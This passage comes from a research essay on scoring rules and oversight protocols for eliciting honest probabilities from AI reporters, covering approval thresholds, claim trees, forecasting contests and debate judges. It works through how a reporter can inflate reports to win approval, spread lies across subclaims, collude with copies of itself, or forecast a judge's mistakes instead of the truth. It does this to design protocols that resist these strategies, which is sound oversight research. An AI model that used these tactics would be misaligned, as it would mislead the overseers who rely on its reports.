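Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports of 0 or 1. The possible error shrinks as reports have less influence on the outcome. If that influence is bounded, they can design scores that make the error arbitrarily small for yes-or-no claims, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10 percent were common. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of this kind and constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation.

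Conditional forecasts can remove the performative effect. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always prevents many cases, and many cases always occur without it, then any unconditional forecast turns out wrong. Two conditional forecasts, that many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, are correct whatever the officials do. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the officials' choice. But the officials will observe the outcome under only one of the two conditions, so the forecaster again has a reason to steer their choice.

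### Evidence and effect

A conditional forecast can be honest and accurate but still misleading as a guide to action. Suppose a company sends all its risky software changes to a senior reviewer and none of its simple ones. Review lowers the failure rate of risky changes from 30 to 20 percent, and would lower the rate for simple changes from 8 to 5 percent. A forecaster who knows only whether a change went to review should give reviewed changes a 20 percent chance of failure and unreviewed ones 8 percent. An overseer who mistook this difference for the effect of review would conclude that review makes failure more likely, and would abolish it.

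The 20 percent is an evidential conditional, because it includes what can be inferred about a change from its being sent to review. To decide, the overseer needs the causal conditional, which is the probability of failure if the overseer sends this change to review. Boeken and colleagues point out that an overseer who picks the best-looking option needs forecasts of the causal effect. In their model the two conditionals are equal, because they assume that nothing hidden influences both the choice and the outcome.

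Random selection with scaled payments elicits the causal conditional even if the overseer uses private information to set the chances. The overseer must divide each payment by the chance it actually used. Whatever the overseer knows, the chances then cancel, so the forecaster expects the same payment as if the overseer had tested every option on every change. This doesn't work for simple changes if the review policy never picks them, because their chance is zero.

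The overseer, however, needs evidential conditionals to combine subclaims in a tree, such as the reporter's 0.75 for B given A. That number would mislead an overseer who was deciding what to fix. If the engineers rewrite the new function so that A is certainly true, the library on the servers stays the same, so the probability of B is still 0.7. The probability that the release is safe therefore rises to 0.7, not 0.75.

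## Reports that also win approval

In the examples so far, the reporter steered the overseer's choice only to raise its own score. A reporter may also benefit directly from a particular decision. If developers reward an AI both for accurate probabilities and for getting its work released, its report on the payroll change can earn reward when the overseer compares it with the outcome, and more reward if it leads the overseer to release the change.

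Boutilier illustrates the problem with a mayor who is planning a ceremony. The mayor will use the town park, or rent a banquet hall if rain looks too likely. The hall's owner is related to the weather forecaster. Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the reported probability of rain is at least 0.5, and the rental is worth as much to the forecaster as 0.04 points of Brier score. A forecaster who believes 0.4 and reports 0.5 loses 0.01 in expected score and gains 0.04 from the rental. The forecaster's total reward is therefore not strictly proper, even though the Brier score is.

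### Deducting the stake

A mayor who knows the stake can cancel it by paying the Brier score minus 0.04 whenever the town rents the hall. The forecaster then gains nothing from the rental and has only the score to maximize. Boutilier proves that every payment that makes honesty optimal is a proper score minus the forecaster's stake in whatever decision the report produced. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the threshold in advance, and only needs to announce the score and promise to deduct the stake afterwards.

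The deduction can make forecasters reluctant to take part, especially if they expect to get the decision they want by staying silent. To ensure that a forecaster takes part, the mayor may have to offer as much as the gap between the forecaster's best and worst outcomes. Boutilier therefore recommends experts whose stakes are small or whose interests match the decision maker's. This problem matters less for an AI in training, which can't decline to take part.

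Deducting the stake is harder when the mayor knows it only roughly. If the mayor knows the value of each decision to within 0.01 and always deducts the low estimate, the forecaster can gain at most 0.01 by lying. Under the Brier score, a lie of size d lowers the forecaster's expected reward by d², so no profitable lie is larger than 0.1. Such a lie changes the decision only if the forecaster's belief is within 0.1 of the threshold, where the park and the hall are nearly equally good choices. Boutilier suggests using a score that bends more sharply near the threshold, so that it penalizes lies most where they could do harm.

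### Setting the bar when the score is fixed

Lovén and Tarkoma study an overseer who can't make this deduction. Someone else has already fixed the score, for example through an audit standard or an earlier stage of training, and the overseer controls only how approval depends on the report.

The reporter believes that its proposed action will succeed with probability p, and it reports r. It receives β times a strictly proper score. Approval is worth γ to it, and the overseer grants approval with probability q(r), having committed to the rule q in advance. Apart from a term that the report can't change, the reporter's expected payoff is

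γq(r) − βD(p, r),

where D is the misreporting cost. Only the ratio γ/β matters, which is the worth of approval measured in units of score. The model assumes that the overseer scores the report even after refusing approval, so someone would have to test a blocked payroll change on a copy of the servers.

The overseer wants to approve actions whose probability of success is above a break-even point. If a safe release is worth 3 to the overseer, a faulty one −7 and a blocked one 0, the break-even point is 0.7, where the expected gain of 0.7 × 3 equals the expected loss of 0.3 × 7.

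The least disruptive way to use the report is an affine rule, under which the probability of approval is a straight-line function of r. With q(r) = r, γ/β = 0.04 and the Brier score, every reporter adds 0.02 to its honest probability, as long as the total stays below 1, and the overseer can subtract it. But this rule is bad at screening. A reporter whose honest probability is 0.3 wins approval 32 percent of the time, even though the overseer would never knowingly approve such a release.

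Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer's best approval rule is never affine, provided that approval isn't worth too much to the reporter. Perfect screening requires approval to jump from never to always as the reporter's belief passes 0.7, and a straight line can't jump. They also show that, under a smooth strictly proper score, honesty is optimal for every reporter only if the overseer approves everyone with the same probability, whatever they report. An overseer who chooses the best available rule therefore creates a reason to misreport.

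Under a rule that approves any report of at least 0.7, reporters whose honest estimate is between 0.5 and 0.7 will report 0.7, because exaggerating by up to 0.2 lowers their expected score by at most 0.04. The payroll reporter, which gives the release a 0.6 chance of being safe, would therefore report 0.7.

The overseer can fix this by raising the bar to what Lovén and Tarkoma call the reserve, the report r₀ at which a reporter exactly at the break-even point would pay as much for pretending as approval is worth:

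D(0.7, r₀) = γ/β.

Under the Brier score this becomes (r₀ − 0.7)² = 0.04, so the reserve is 0.9.

| Belief | Best report, bar at 0.7 | Approval? | Best report, bar at 0.9 | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | No | 0.45 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.60 | No |
| 0.69 | 0.70 | Yes | 0.69 | No |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.95 | Yes |

With the approval threshold at 0.9, a reporter whose true probability is 0.75 loses 0.0225 by inflating its report to 0.9 and gains approval worth 0.04. A reporter whose true probability is 0.69 would lose 0.0441, so it reports honestly and the overseer rejects it. The overseer makes the same decisions it would make if it could read the reporters' beliefs, even though every reporter with a true probability between 0.7 and 0.9 lies.

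The reserve doesn't depend on how common good and bad proposals are, unlike the reserve price in an auction, which depends on how the bidders' valuations are distributed. It does depend on the score, and under the log score a ratio of 0.04 puts the reserve at about 0.82. An overseer who used 0.9 anyway would turn away everyone whose belief is between 0.7 and about 0.81.

### When no bar is high enough

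A reserve exists only if γ/β is at most D(0.7, 1), the expected score that the break-even reporter loses by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, that limit is 0.3², or 0.09. If approval were worth 0.16, every reporter whose probability is 0.6 or higher would claim certainty. The overseer could separate those above 0.7 from those below by approving a random 56 percent of reports of 1, which would lower the expected value of approval to 0.09. But it would also block 44 percent of the proposals it wants. Lovén and Tarkoma show that an overseer who insists on rejecting everyone below the break-even point can do no better.

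The limit tightens quickly as the overseer becomes more cautious. If a faulty release does 99 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the break-even point is 0.99 and the limit is 0.0001. With γ/β still at 0.04, the overseer could approve a claim of certainty at most once in 400 times. The log score has no such limit, because its penalties are unbounded.

### How steep the rule must be

The overseer can replace the sudden cutoff at 0.9 with a probability of approval that rises in a straight line from 0 at a report of 0.8 to 1 at 0.9, and still sort perfectly. The slope is 10, so each extra 0.01 in the report adds 0.1 to the probability of approval. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the critical slope and prove that no rule with a gentler slope sorts everyone correctly. Under the Brier score, the critical slope is 2 divided by the distance from the break-even point to the reserve.

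A line that raises the chance of approval from 0 at a report of 0.7 to 1 at a report of 0.9 is half as steep. With this line, every reporter that seeks partial approval adds 0.1 to its belief. A reporter that believes 0.75 reports 0.85 and wins approval 75 percent of the time, while one that believes 0.68 reports 0.78 and wins it 40 percent of the time. When the slope is just below critical, the smallest achievable loss under the usual scores grows with the cube of the shortfall, so halving the shortfall cuts the loss to about an eighth.

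If approval matters less to the reporter, the reporter inflates less, but the rule has to be steeper. At γ/β = 0.0004, the reserve is only 0.72 and the critical slope is 100. A human approver whose willingness to approve rises gradually with stated confidence is unlikely to have a slope that steep.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, looked for bunching at the bar in a language model's reports. They sampled up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions from Qwen-2.5-7B and used the average probability the model gave to the words in each answer as its reported confidence. For each question, a program then selected the answer with the best sum of a Brier score and, in most runs, a bonus for confidence above a bar. When the bar was 0.7 and the model's accuracy on a question was below it, 66 percent of the selected answers had confidence between 0.7 and 0.8,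 compared with 19 percent without selection. The program knew the correct answers and the model was not trained, so the experiment shows which reports score best, but not that a model would learn to make them.

Lovén and colleagues point out that an honest report is still a local optimum under a sharp cutoff, so a reporter that tries only small changes during training may never find that jumping to 0.9 would raise its reward. If its reports vary randomly and symmetrically around the honest value, as with Gaussian noise, some of them pass the cutoff by chance, and training then pushes the average report upward.

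### If the overseer misjudges the stake

To set the reserve, the overseer must know γ/β, which depends on the reporter's training. With a Brier score and a bar of 0.9, the lowest belief that wins approval is 0.9 − √(γ/β). If the overseer assumes a ratio of 0.04, the intended cutoff is 0.7. If the true ratio is 0.09, every reporter with a belief of 0.6 or above wins approval. If it is 0.01, the overseer rejects reporters with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.8. With beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, perfect sorting in the payroll example is worth 0.45 per decision on average, and either mistake lowers that to 0.40.

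The overseer can estimate the ratio from the reports. Reporters stop being honest at the probability where inflation begins to benefit them, so there should be a gap in the reports between that point and the bar, and a cluster at the bar itself. If the gap begins at 0.6 instead of 0.7, the ratio is 0.09, and the overseer should raise the bar to 1. This works only if the overseer sees many reports from reporters with the same stake. A reporter that expected the bar to move might also change its reports to keep the bar low, which Lovén and Tarkoma's model doesn't address because it covers only a single interaction.

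The value of approval may also differ from task to task. Lovén and colleagues note that sometimes no single bar can then sort everyone correctly. If approval is worth 0.04 on some tasks and 0.01 on others, the right bars are 0.9 and 0.8, so an overseer who can't tell the tasks apart must get some decisions wrong.

### Inflation through the subclaims

False reports do no harm if the overseer only needs to decide whether to approve. They do harm if something else also uses the reported probabilities, as the aggregator does in a claim tree. If the approval threshold is 0.9, a reporter that believes 0.75 and one that believes 0.89 both report 0.9, so no correction can recover their beliefs from their reports.

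The results on reserves and steepness also apply only to a single probability about a yes-or-no outcome. A reporter that states several probabilities can choose which ones to inflate. Lovén and Tarkoma find that the bar then becomes a surface whose best shape depends on the score. They don't analyse claim trees, but a direct calculation shows what can go wrong with them.

Suppose a main claim is true exactly when ten independent subclaims are all true, and the reporter believes each subclaim with probability 0.9. The main claim then has probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. If the reporter states 0.93 for each subclaim, the overseer multiplies the reports and gets 0.484. Each exaggeration raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.0009, for a total of 0.009. If the overseer had instead asked for the main claim's probability and scored only that report, moving it from 0.349 to 0.484 would have raised the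 expected penalty by 0.018.

Splitting the claim has halved the penalty for the distortion. With n equal and independent subclaims, each with probability p, the penalty for slightly inflating the main claim through its subclaims is 1/(np²ⁿ⁻²) times the penalty for inflating it directly by the same amount. With ten subclaims at 0.99, the penalty is about an eighth as large. With ten at 0.8, it is over five times as large, so splitting doesn't always help the liar. But if the main claim's probability stays the same as the number of subclaims grows, the penalty eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/n.

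This can defeat the reserve. In the earlier example, with a break-even point of 0.7 and γ/β = 0.04, the overseer might approve if the product of the ten reports is at least 0.9. A reporter that gives each subclaim a probability of 0.965, and therefore the main claim 0.7, can then win approval by reporting 0.99 for each subclaim, at a total loss of 0.006. Inflating the reports to win approval is worthwhile even for a reporter that gives the main claim a probability of only 0.46. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the break-even reporter can claim certainty on all ten subclaims at a total loss of 0.012.

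A reporter that is sure of nine subclaims and gives the tenth 0.7 also gives the main claim 0.7, but it loses the full 0.04 in score if it exaggerates to reach 0.9. The loss from exaggerating therefore depends on how the reporter's doubt is spread across the subclaims, and no single approval threshold on the product of the subclaim probabilities can sort both kinds of reporter correctly.

If the overseer scores every subclaim with the log score, spreading a lie over the subclaims doesn't reduce the expected penalty. The ten exaggerations from 0.9 to 0.93 carry a total expected penalty of 0.062, compared with 0.037 for the matching lie about the main claim. In general, the log score's expected penalty for misreporting a full joint distribution is at least as large as its penalty for misreporting any single claim computed from it.

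### Reducing the incentive to inflate

An overseer who can find out whether the main claim is true can also score the main claim, using the product of the reports as its stated probability. Moving the ten-subclaim product from 0.349 to 0.484 then adds 0.027 to the expected Brier penalty instead of 0.009. For the reporter with ten subclaims at 0.965, reaching the bar of 0.9 would add 0.046, which is more than approval is worth. This is practical for payroll software, which can be tested with a trial run, but many main claims have no such test.

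Giving the subclaim scores more weight relative to approval also helps. In that example, the weight would have to more than triple before any bar could exclude the break-even reporter, and finer splits would need even more weight.

Another option is to limit how much the report can affect approval. For a single report under the Brier score, if the probability of approval rises with a slope of at most 1 and γ/β is 0.04, no reporter has an incentive to inflate by more than 0.02. The drawback is poor screening, since the critical slope in the payroll example is 10.

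The overseer could also try to catch inflation by comparing reports with outcomes, but this is slow. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.1 with error rates of 5 percent. Detecting an inflation of 0.03, as in the ten-subclaim example, takes about 6,700.

If the overseer controls the reward and knows γ, it can use Boutilier's solution and subtract γ from the reward whenever it approves. Lovén and Tarkoma show that, when a reserve exists, this makes reports honest but does not improve approval decisions. It is still worth doing in a claim tree because the aggregator needs honest numbers.

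Lovén and colleagues propose using separate systems: an actor that proposes the work, and a critic that reports the probability the overseer uses and is trained only for accuracy. The critic then does best by reporting honestly, and the overseer doesn't need to know how much the actor values approval. However, the critic must have the same information as the actor, and its training must not indirectly reward it for approvals. Its estimates must also be accurate near the approval threshold. If they are typically off by a small amount σ, the share of bad proposals that get through grows in proportion to σ, while the critic's Brier score falls only in proportion to σ². An error of 0.05 lowers the score by just 0.0025 points, so a critic with an excellent score can still let through a noticeable number of faulty releases.

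## Contests between forecasters

Developers who reward a critic only for being more accurate than another critic can give it a reason to lie. Suppose two critics both believe that C, the claim that the payroll change is safe, has a probability of 0.6. Once the developers know whether the release was safe, they reward the critic with the better Brier score, tossing a coin if there is a tie. If both critics report 0.6, each wins half the time. If one reports 0.61 instead, it gets the better score whenever C is true, so it wins with probability 0.6. The exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by 0.0001 but raises its chance of being rewarded from 0.5 to 0.6.

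The other critic can retake the lead by reporting 0.62, and so on up to 1. Once both report 1, neither gains by changing, because a critic with a lower report wins only if C is false, which has probability 0.4. Both critics end up reporting 1 whenever their shared belief is above one half, so the overseer can't tell a shared belief of 0.6 from one of 0.95.

The best forecaster may also have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice can win only if she reports a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, which lets her win half the time.

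### Exaggerating from behind, hedging from in front

Most forecasters care about their scores as well as their rank. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two such forecasters and found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. They also studied the equilibrium when the rival cares about rank too.

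In a simple version with the two critics, suppose each receives its Brier score, plus 0.2 points for winning. It is then an equilibrium for each critic to pick a report at random between 0.6 and 0.8, favouring the higher end, with an average of 0.73. Each critic still wins half the time, but the exaggeration lowers its expected score by 0.02. As Lichtendahl and Winkler point out, exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. An overseer might then wrongly blame the critics' beliefs for the poor calibration.

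Some real contestants deliberately submit probabilities that differ from their honest ones to improve their chances of placing well. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, to predict the games of a college basketball tournament. Landgraf modelled the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. In an interview reposted in *wisdom of week 20* (2017), Landgraf estimated that honest probabilities would have had a 15 percent chance of a top-five finish, compared with 25 percent for the optimized submission. Both figures come from Landgraf's own simulations, and the 25 percent figure covers two entries, so the extra entry may explain part of the difference.

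*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) showed that a large number of events does not guarantee that contestants will be honest, although many people had assumed it would. In the paper's setting, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The others know nothing, so their honest report is always 0.5.

Suppose the informed forecaster knows that the more likely answer to each question has a probability of 0.9. If everyone is honest, it wins as long as fewer than 30 percent of the more likely answers turn out wrong. If it reports 0.7 instead, it wins as long as fewer than 40 percent do. Hedging lowers its expected score by 0.04 per question but makes it less likely to lose. Monroe and colleagues prove that in this setting, even with arbitrarily many events, there is no equilibrium in which everyone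 reports close to their beliefs.

Forecasters who expect to lose have the opposite motive. Suppose there is a single question and one uninformed rival. In equilibrium, the informed forecaster reports certainty in the more likely answer, and the rival reports certainty in an answer chosen at random. The rival then wins 30 percent of the time, whereas an honest report of 0.5 would win only 10 percent of the time.

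Two forecasters of similar skill may be nearly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes. Each one's chance of winning then rises almost linearly with its score, so maximizing its score nearly maximizes its chance of winning. But as events accumulate, even a small difference in skill makes the winner predictable, and the relationship is no longer close to linear. With more than two forecasters, each has to beat the best of the rest, which again encourages exaggeration. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that they don't know whether they are far ahead or far behind.

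Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, found that winner-take-all contests make forecasts too different from one another. Forecasters who instead want a reputation for being well informed move their forecasts toward the prior mean if their audience expects them to be honest.

### A lottery for each point

In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proved that no contest can make honesty strictly best for everyone unless it picks the winner partly at random. With only one event, a forecaster's report can have four effects: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must have the same effect. The argument also works for more events, where the list of effects is longer but finite.

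Their repair is a lottery that awards one point for each event. Suppose there are n forecasters, and forecaster i earns a strictly proper score Sᵢ between 0 and 1. It receives the point with probability

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n)(Sᵢ − the average score of the other forecasters).

The difference in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so fᵢ lies between 0 and 2/n. The probabilities also add up to 1, because the differences sum to zero over all the forecasters. Each score is added once and subtracted n − 1 times, divided by n − 1 each time.

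Forecaster i's report affects only its own score, Sᵢ, so the report that maximizes that score's expected value also maximizes the forecaster's chance of winning the point. For the critic that believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.61 now lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0.49995.

Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also produce valid probabilities, but forecasters could then gain by misreporting their beliefs. If a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.5 and the rival reports 1, the forecaster would expect to win 71 percent of the time by reporting 0.5 and 74 percent by reporting 0.8. The log score is unbounded, so the overseer can't use it in the lottery either.

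After all the events, the forecaster with the most points wins. Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty is strictly best in this contest if two conditions hold. The first is that every score stays below 1, which the overseer can ensure by shrinking the scores slightly. The second is that a forecaster's beliefs are independent across events, meaning that neither the outcome of one event nor the rivals' reports on it would change the forecaster's beliefs about another. The forecaster can then treat each event separately, and a better chance of winning any one point always improves its chance of winning the contest.

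Claim trees often violate this assumption. The payroll reporter's probability for B depends on whether A is true, so the proof doesn't cover a contest on A and B. Another version allows any correlation between events. The overseer draws one event at random and gives the whole prize to the winner of that event's lottery. But among 100 forecasters, even a perfect one has at most a 2 percent chance of winning.

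### Accepting small lies

The point lottery is also slow to find a good forecaster, because even a perfect one has at most a 2/n chance at each point. Frongillo and colleagues proved that the number of events it needs grows roughly in proportion to n log n. They proposed a faster method that tolerates small lies, based on multiplicative weights, a standard machine-learning algorithm. The overseer adds up each forecaster's Brier scores and picks a winner at random, with chances proportional to

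exp(η × total score),

where η is a small number chosen by the overseer. If η is 0.0025, a one-point lead makes a forecaster only 0.25 percent more likely to be picked than its rival. A single event can therefore change the chances only slightly, and over such a small range the chance of winning is almost a straight line in the score. Frongillo and colleagues prove that any report more than 4η from the forecaster's belief, here 0.01, is worse than some other report whatever the rivals do.

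They measure accuracy as 1 minus the average squared gap between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. Their formulas give the number of events that is enough to pick, with 95 percent probability, a forecaster whose accuracy is within 0.1 of the best:

| Method | 100 forecasters | 10,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score, if everyone were honest | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Point lottery | 444,000 | 68 million |
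| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 | 258,000 |

These guarantees are for the worst case, so fewer events may be enough in practice. But 0.1 is a generous margin, since a forecaster whose beliefs are off by 0.3 on every event is still within 0.1 of a perfect one.

The number of events needed with multiplicative weights grows with log n, as it does when contestants are honest, so with many forecasters this method needs far fewer events than the lottery. But the constant is about a hundred times larger than for honest contestants, and the proof assumes that events are independent and that forecasters wouldn't change their beliefs on seeing a rival's report. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) studies the method for events correlated within blocks.

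Either method would have needed far more data than the Kaggle contest provided. Its 442 contestants gave probabilities for all 2,278 possible pairings of 68 teams, but a knockout tournament with 68 teams has only 67 games.

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say that they know of no meaningful competition that has used either method, and that organizers still strongly prefer to pick the forecaster with the highest score. They trace the problem to noise in the outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecaster who reported 0.06 gets a terrible score. They prove that, under assumptions such as symmetric errors, honesty can be an equilibrium if a contest scores reports against the true probabilities.

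Since nobody knows the true probabilities, WOMAC estimates them by averaging the reports of the best other forecasters, whom it identifies from the outcomes, and compares each forecaster with that average. In data from a 2023 contest with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, these scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than ordinary scores. The honesty proof doesn't extend to the estimated probabilities, and past data can't show how forecasters would respond to the new rule.

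### Paying the difference in scores

An overseer that doesn't need a single winner can avoid these problems. In *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) give each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. These rewards sum to zero, and each forecaster still does best by being honest, because its report doesn't affect the amount subtracted. The critic that reports 0.61 instead of 0.6 loses 0.0001 on average. Correlation between events doesn't distort this incentive, because each forecaster's total is the sum of its rewards on the individual events. Hudson's joint scoring of forecasts that guide a decision uses the same subtraction.

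Paying forecasters the difference between their proper scores preserves the incentive to report honestly because each forecaster's payment rises linearly with their own score. Being zero-sum is not enough to ensure this, since a winner-take-all contest in which the loser pays the winner is also zero-sum but can reward dishonest reports.

Collusion can undermine this contest. Suppose two of three critics assign a claim probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. If they agree to report 0.7 each, their combined score rises by 0.02 whether the claim is true or false, and their combined payment rises by 0.01 at the third critic's expense. The overseer never learns that they disagreed. If all the forecasters collude, as copies of one model might, lying together does not reduce their combined payment, just as in Hudson's design.

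Each forecaster must also report without seeing the other's report. Suppose a critic believes 0.6, and its rival will see its report and then state the midpoint between that and 0.5. An honest report would help the rival, so the critic does best by reporting about 0.57. If the rival simply copied the report, the critic would score zero whatever it reported.

Even with sealed reports, rivals' information can distort a contest that weights a forecaster's score by the others' reports. Witkowski and colleagues analyse a published scheme of this kind, in which honest reporting is optimal if forecasters treat their rivals' reports as fixed. But informed rivals tend to report higher probabilities when the event is going to happen, which gives that outcome more weight. In the paper's example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 does best by reporting 0.843. Using the plain score difference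 avoids this distortion.

Finally, the developers must keep the reward linear in the score during training. Some training methods subtract the group's average score from each score and then divide by the group's standard deviation. With only two reports in the group, the better one always receives the same positive reward and the worse one the same negative reward, however close their scores are. Two critics that report 0.61 and 0.6 are therefore in a winner-take-all contest again.

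### Winning, margins and selection in AI training

Suppose several AI reporters estimate the probabilities of the leaves of a claim tree, and the overseer checks some of the leaves. If training rewards only the reporter with the highest score, reporters that are level or behind have an incentive to exaggerate, and a clear leader has an incentive to hedge. If training instead rewards each reporter for its score minus the average of the others' scores, its incentives are the same as if it were rewarded for its own score alone. Subtracting the average can also make training less noisy, because it cancels some of the luck that affects all the reporters.

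Developers may instead train each model separately on its own score, test them all and deploy the best. This is still a contest, even if no model is trained to win, because the selection favours models that make overconfident guesses and get lucky. Suppose a test has ten independent claims, each equally likely to be true or false given all the available evidence. An honest model reports 0.5 for every claim and scores 0.75. A model that guesses at random and reports each guess with certainty beats the honest model if it gets at least eight right, which happens about 5 percent of the time. With 50 such guessers, the chance that at least one beats the honest model is 94 percent. On new claims, the winning guesser's expected score is only 0.5.

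A longer test largely solves this problem if the models don't adapt to it. With 100 independent claims, each guesser's chance of beating the honest model falls to about one in 11 million. But if all 100 claims depend on which library version the server runs, they may provide little more evidence than one claim. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can reliably find the most accurate forecaster if the events may be copies of one another. Developers can also turn selection into training by repeatedly building the next models from the top scorer, which rewards any habit that helps a model come first.

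Monroe and colleagues conjecture that, given enough events, choosing the contestant with the highest score can still find the best forecaster even when contestants misreport. That might be enough for a developer who only wants to know which model to deploy, but an overseer who feeds the reported probabilities into an aggregator needs them to be honest.

If a protocol's argument for honesty rests on a strictly proper score, it applies to reporters that maximize their own expected score. It also applies when reporters are rewarded by the margin between their scores, as long as the reports are sealed and the reporters don't collude. It doesn't cover rewarding the winner or selecting the top scorer, so a developer who does either needs a separate argument. Similarly, prover-estimator debate has a zero-sum payoff, and its guarantees may not hold if training records only which side won.

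## Subclaims that no one can settle

A proper score compares a report with an outcome, and for many leaf claims the only available outcome is the verdict of a judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate that person. Let v be 1 if the judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. If the reporter states probability r and receives a score of 1 − (r − v)², it maximizes its expected score by stating its honest probability that v will be 1. Its belief about whether the claim is true affects the report only insofar as it helps predict the verdict.

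### Forecasting the judge

Suppose the reporter is 90 percent sure that a claim is false but expects the judge to accept it with probability 0.7.

| Report | Expected score if the verdict settles the claim | Expected score if the truth settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.55 |

The reporter's expected score is 0.36 lower if it states its real belief. In general, if the judge accepts true claims with probability a and false ones with probability b, a reporter with belief p gets the highest expected score by reporting pa + (1 − p)b. The numbers above fit a judge who accepts every true claim and two thirds of the false ones.

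An overseer who knows a and b can calculate p from the report. Purely random mistakes are also easy to reduce. If each judge gets any claim wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority vote of five independent judges is right 94 percent of the time. But if five judges each accept a false claim with probability two thirds, a majority vote accepts it with probability 0.79, and the reporter's best report rises from 0.7 to 0.81. In practice, b also varies from claim to claim. Judges may spot a wrong formula but trust a confident citation, and a reporter that has learned this can predict their mistakes better than the overseer.

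The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets random errors aside because they should average out over training. It requires limits on two systematic errors: how far the human judges depart from the truth, and how far the simulated judge departs from the human judges. Trial debates in mathematics could test the human judges against known answers, but they may be less accurate on questions without known answers.

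### Letting a debater overrule the judge

Irving proposed a partial remedy in UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The remedy assumes that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues for a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a fraction ε of all questions. With unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives this many errors. An argument that depends on one leaf fails if Bob can overrule that leaf without exceeding his limit, but one built on many separate pieces of evidence may survive.

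The guarantee depends on which questions ε refers to. People might be wrong about 1 percent of the questions they ordinarily meet, and trained debaters might steer every debate into that 1 percent. The overseer could instead define ε over the questions that debates reach. It can observe those questions, but it would still have to assume that people rarely get them wrong.

Bob's set is too large to write down, so the proposal is to store a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and ask it about one question at a time, resetting it after each answer. The overseer tries Cliff on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving didn't know how to build it up gradually as the debate moves down the tree.

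A commenter objected that the answers relevant to any one question may be such a tiny share of all answers that Bob can overrule them all. It is also hard to choose ε without knowing the right answers. Someone replied with two suggestions: paying larger expert teams for more accurate answers to some questions, or raising ε until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. The second method sets ε by what keeps the system useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

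Charlie Steiner raised a related problem in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Suppose the human judge rates cheerfully worded claims as probable and gloomily worded ones as improbable. Alice, who writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, can exploit this. Bob, who states the probabilities, might defend himself by predicting the judge's answers, but those answers may not be coherent. If the judge would accept cheerful versions of A and B but reject a gloomy version of C, even though A and B together imply C, Bob must contradict either the judge or himself, and Alice can penalize him for either.

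Irving replied that the safety of debate depends on two conditions. First, the full computation that debate abbreviates, in which people judge every branch, must give safe answers even when slightly perturbed. Second, training must produce something close to that computation. Systematic bias can make the first condition fail before the debate rules matter. Irving thought that better rules might tolerate some kinds of bias, and called the problem "a big issue". One worry was that organizations plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, where people love to be optimistic about new schemes. Irving conceded Steiner's point, since he offered Bob no defence within the existing protocol.

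### Paying reporters for predicting one another

If no verdict can be trusted, the overseer can compare reporters with each other. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced this method, called peer prediction, in 2005. The overseer turns each reporter's observation into a forecast of another reporter's observation, then rewards the reporter by applying a proper scoring rule to that forecast (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016, *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*).

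Suppose nobody can settle whether the new payroll code is maintainable, and the prior probability that it is maintainable is 0.8. Two reviewers read the code separately. Each forms a favourable impression with probability 0.9 if the code is maintainable and 0.4 if it isn't. A reviewer with a favourable impression should expect the other to have one with probability 0.85. After an unfavourable impression, that probability is still 0.6, so a reviewer paid simply for agreeing with the other would say "favourable" whatever their own impression.

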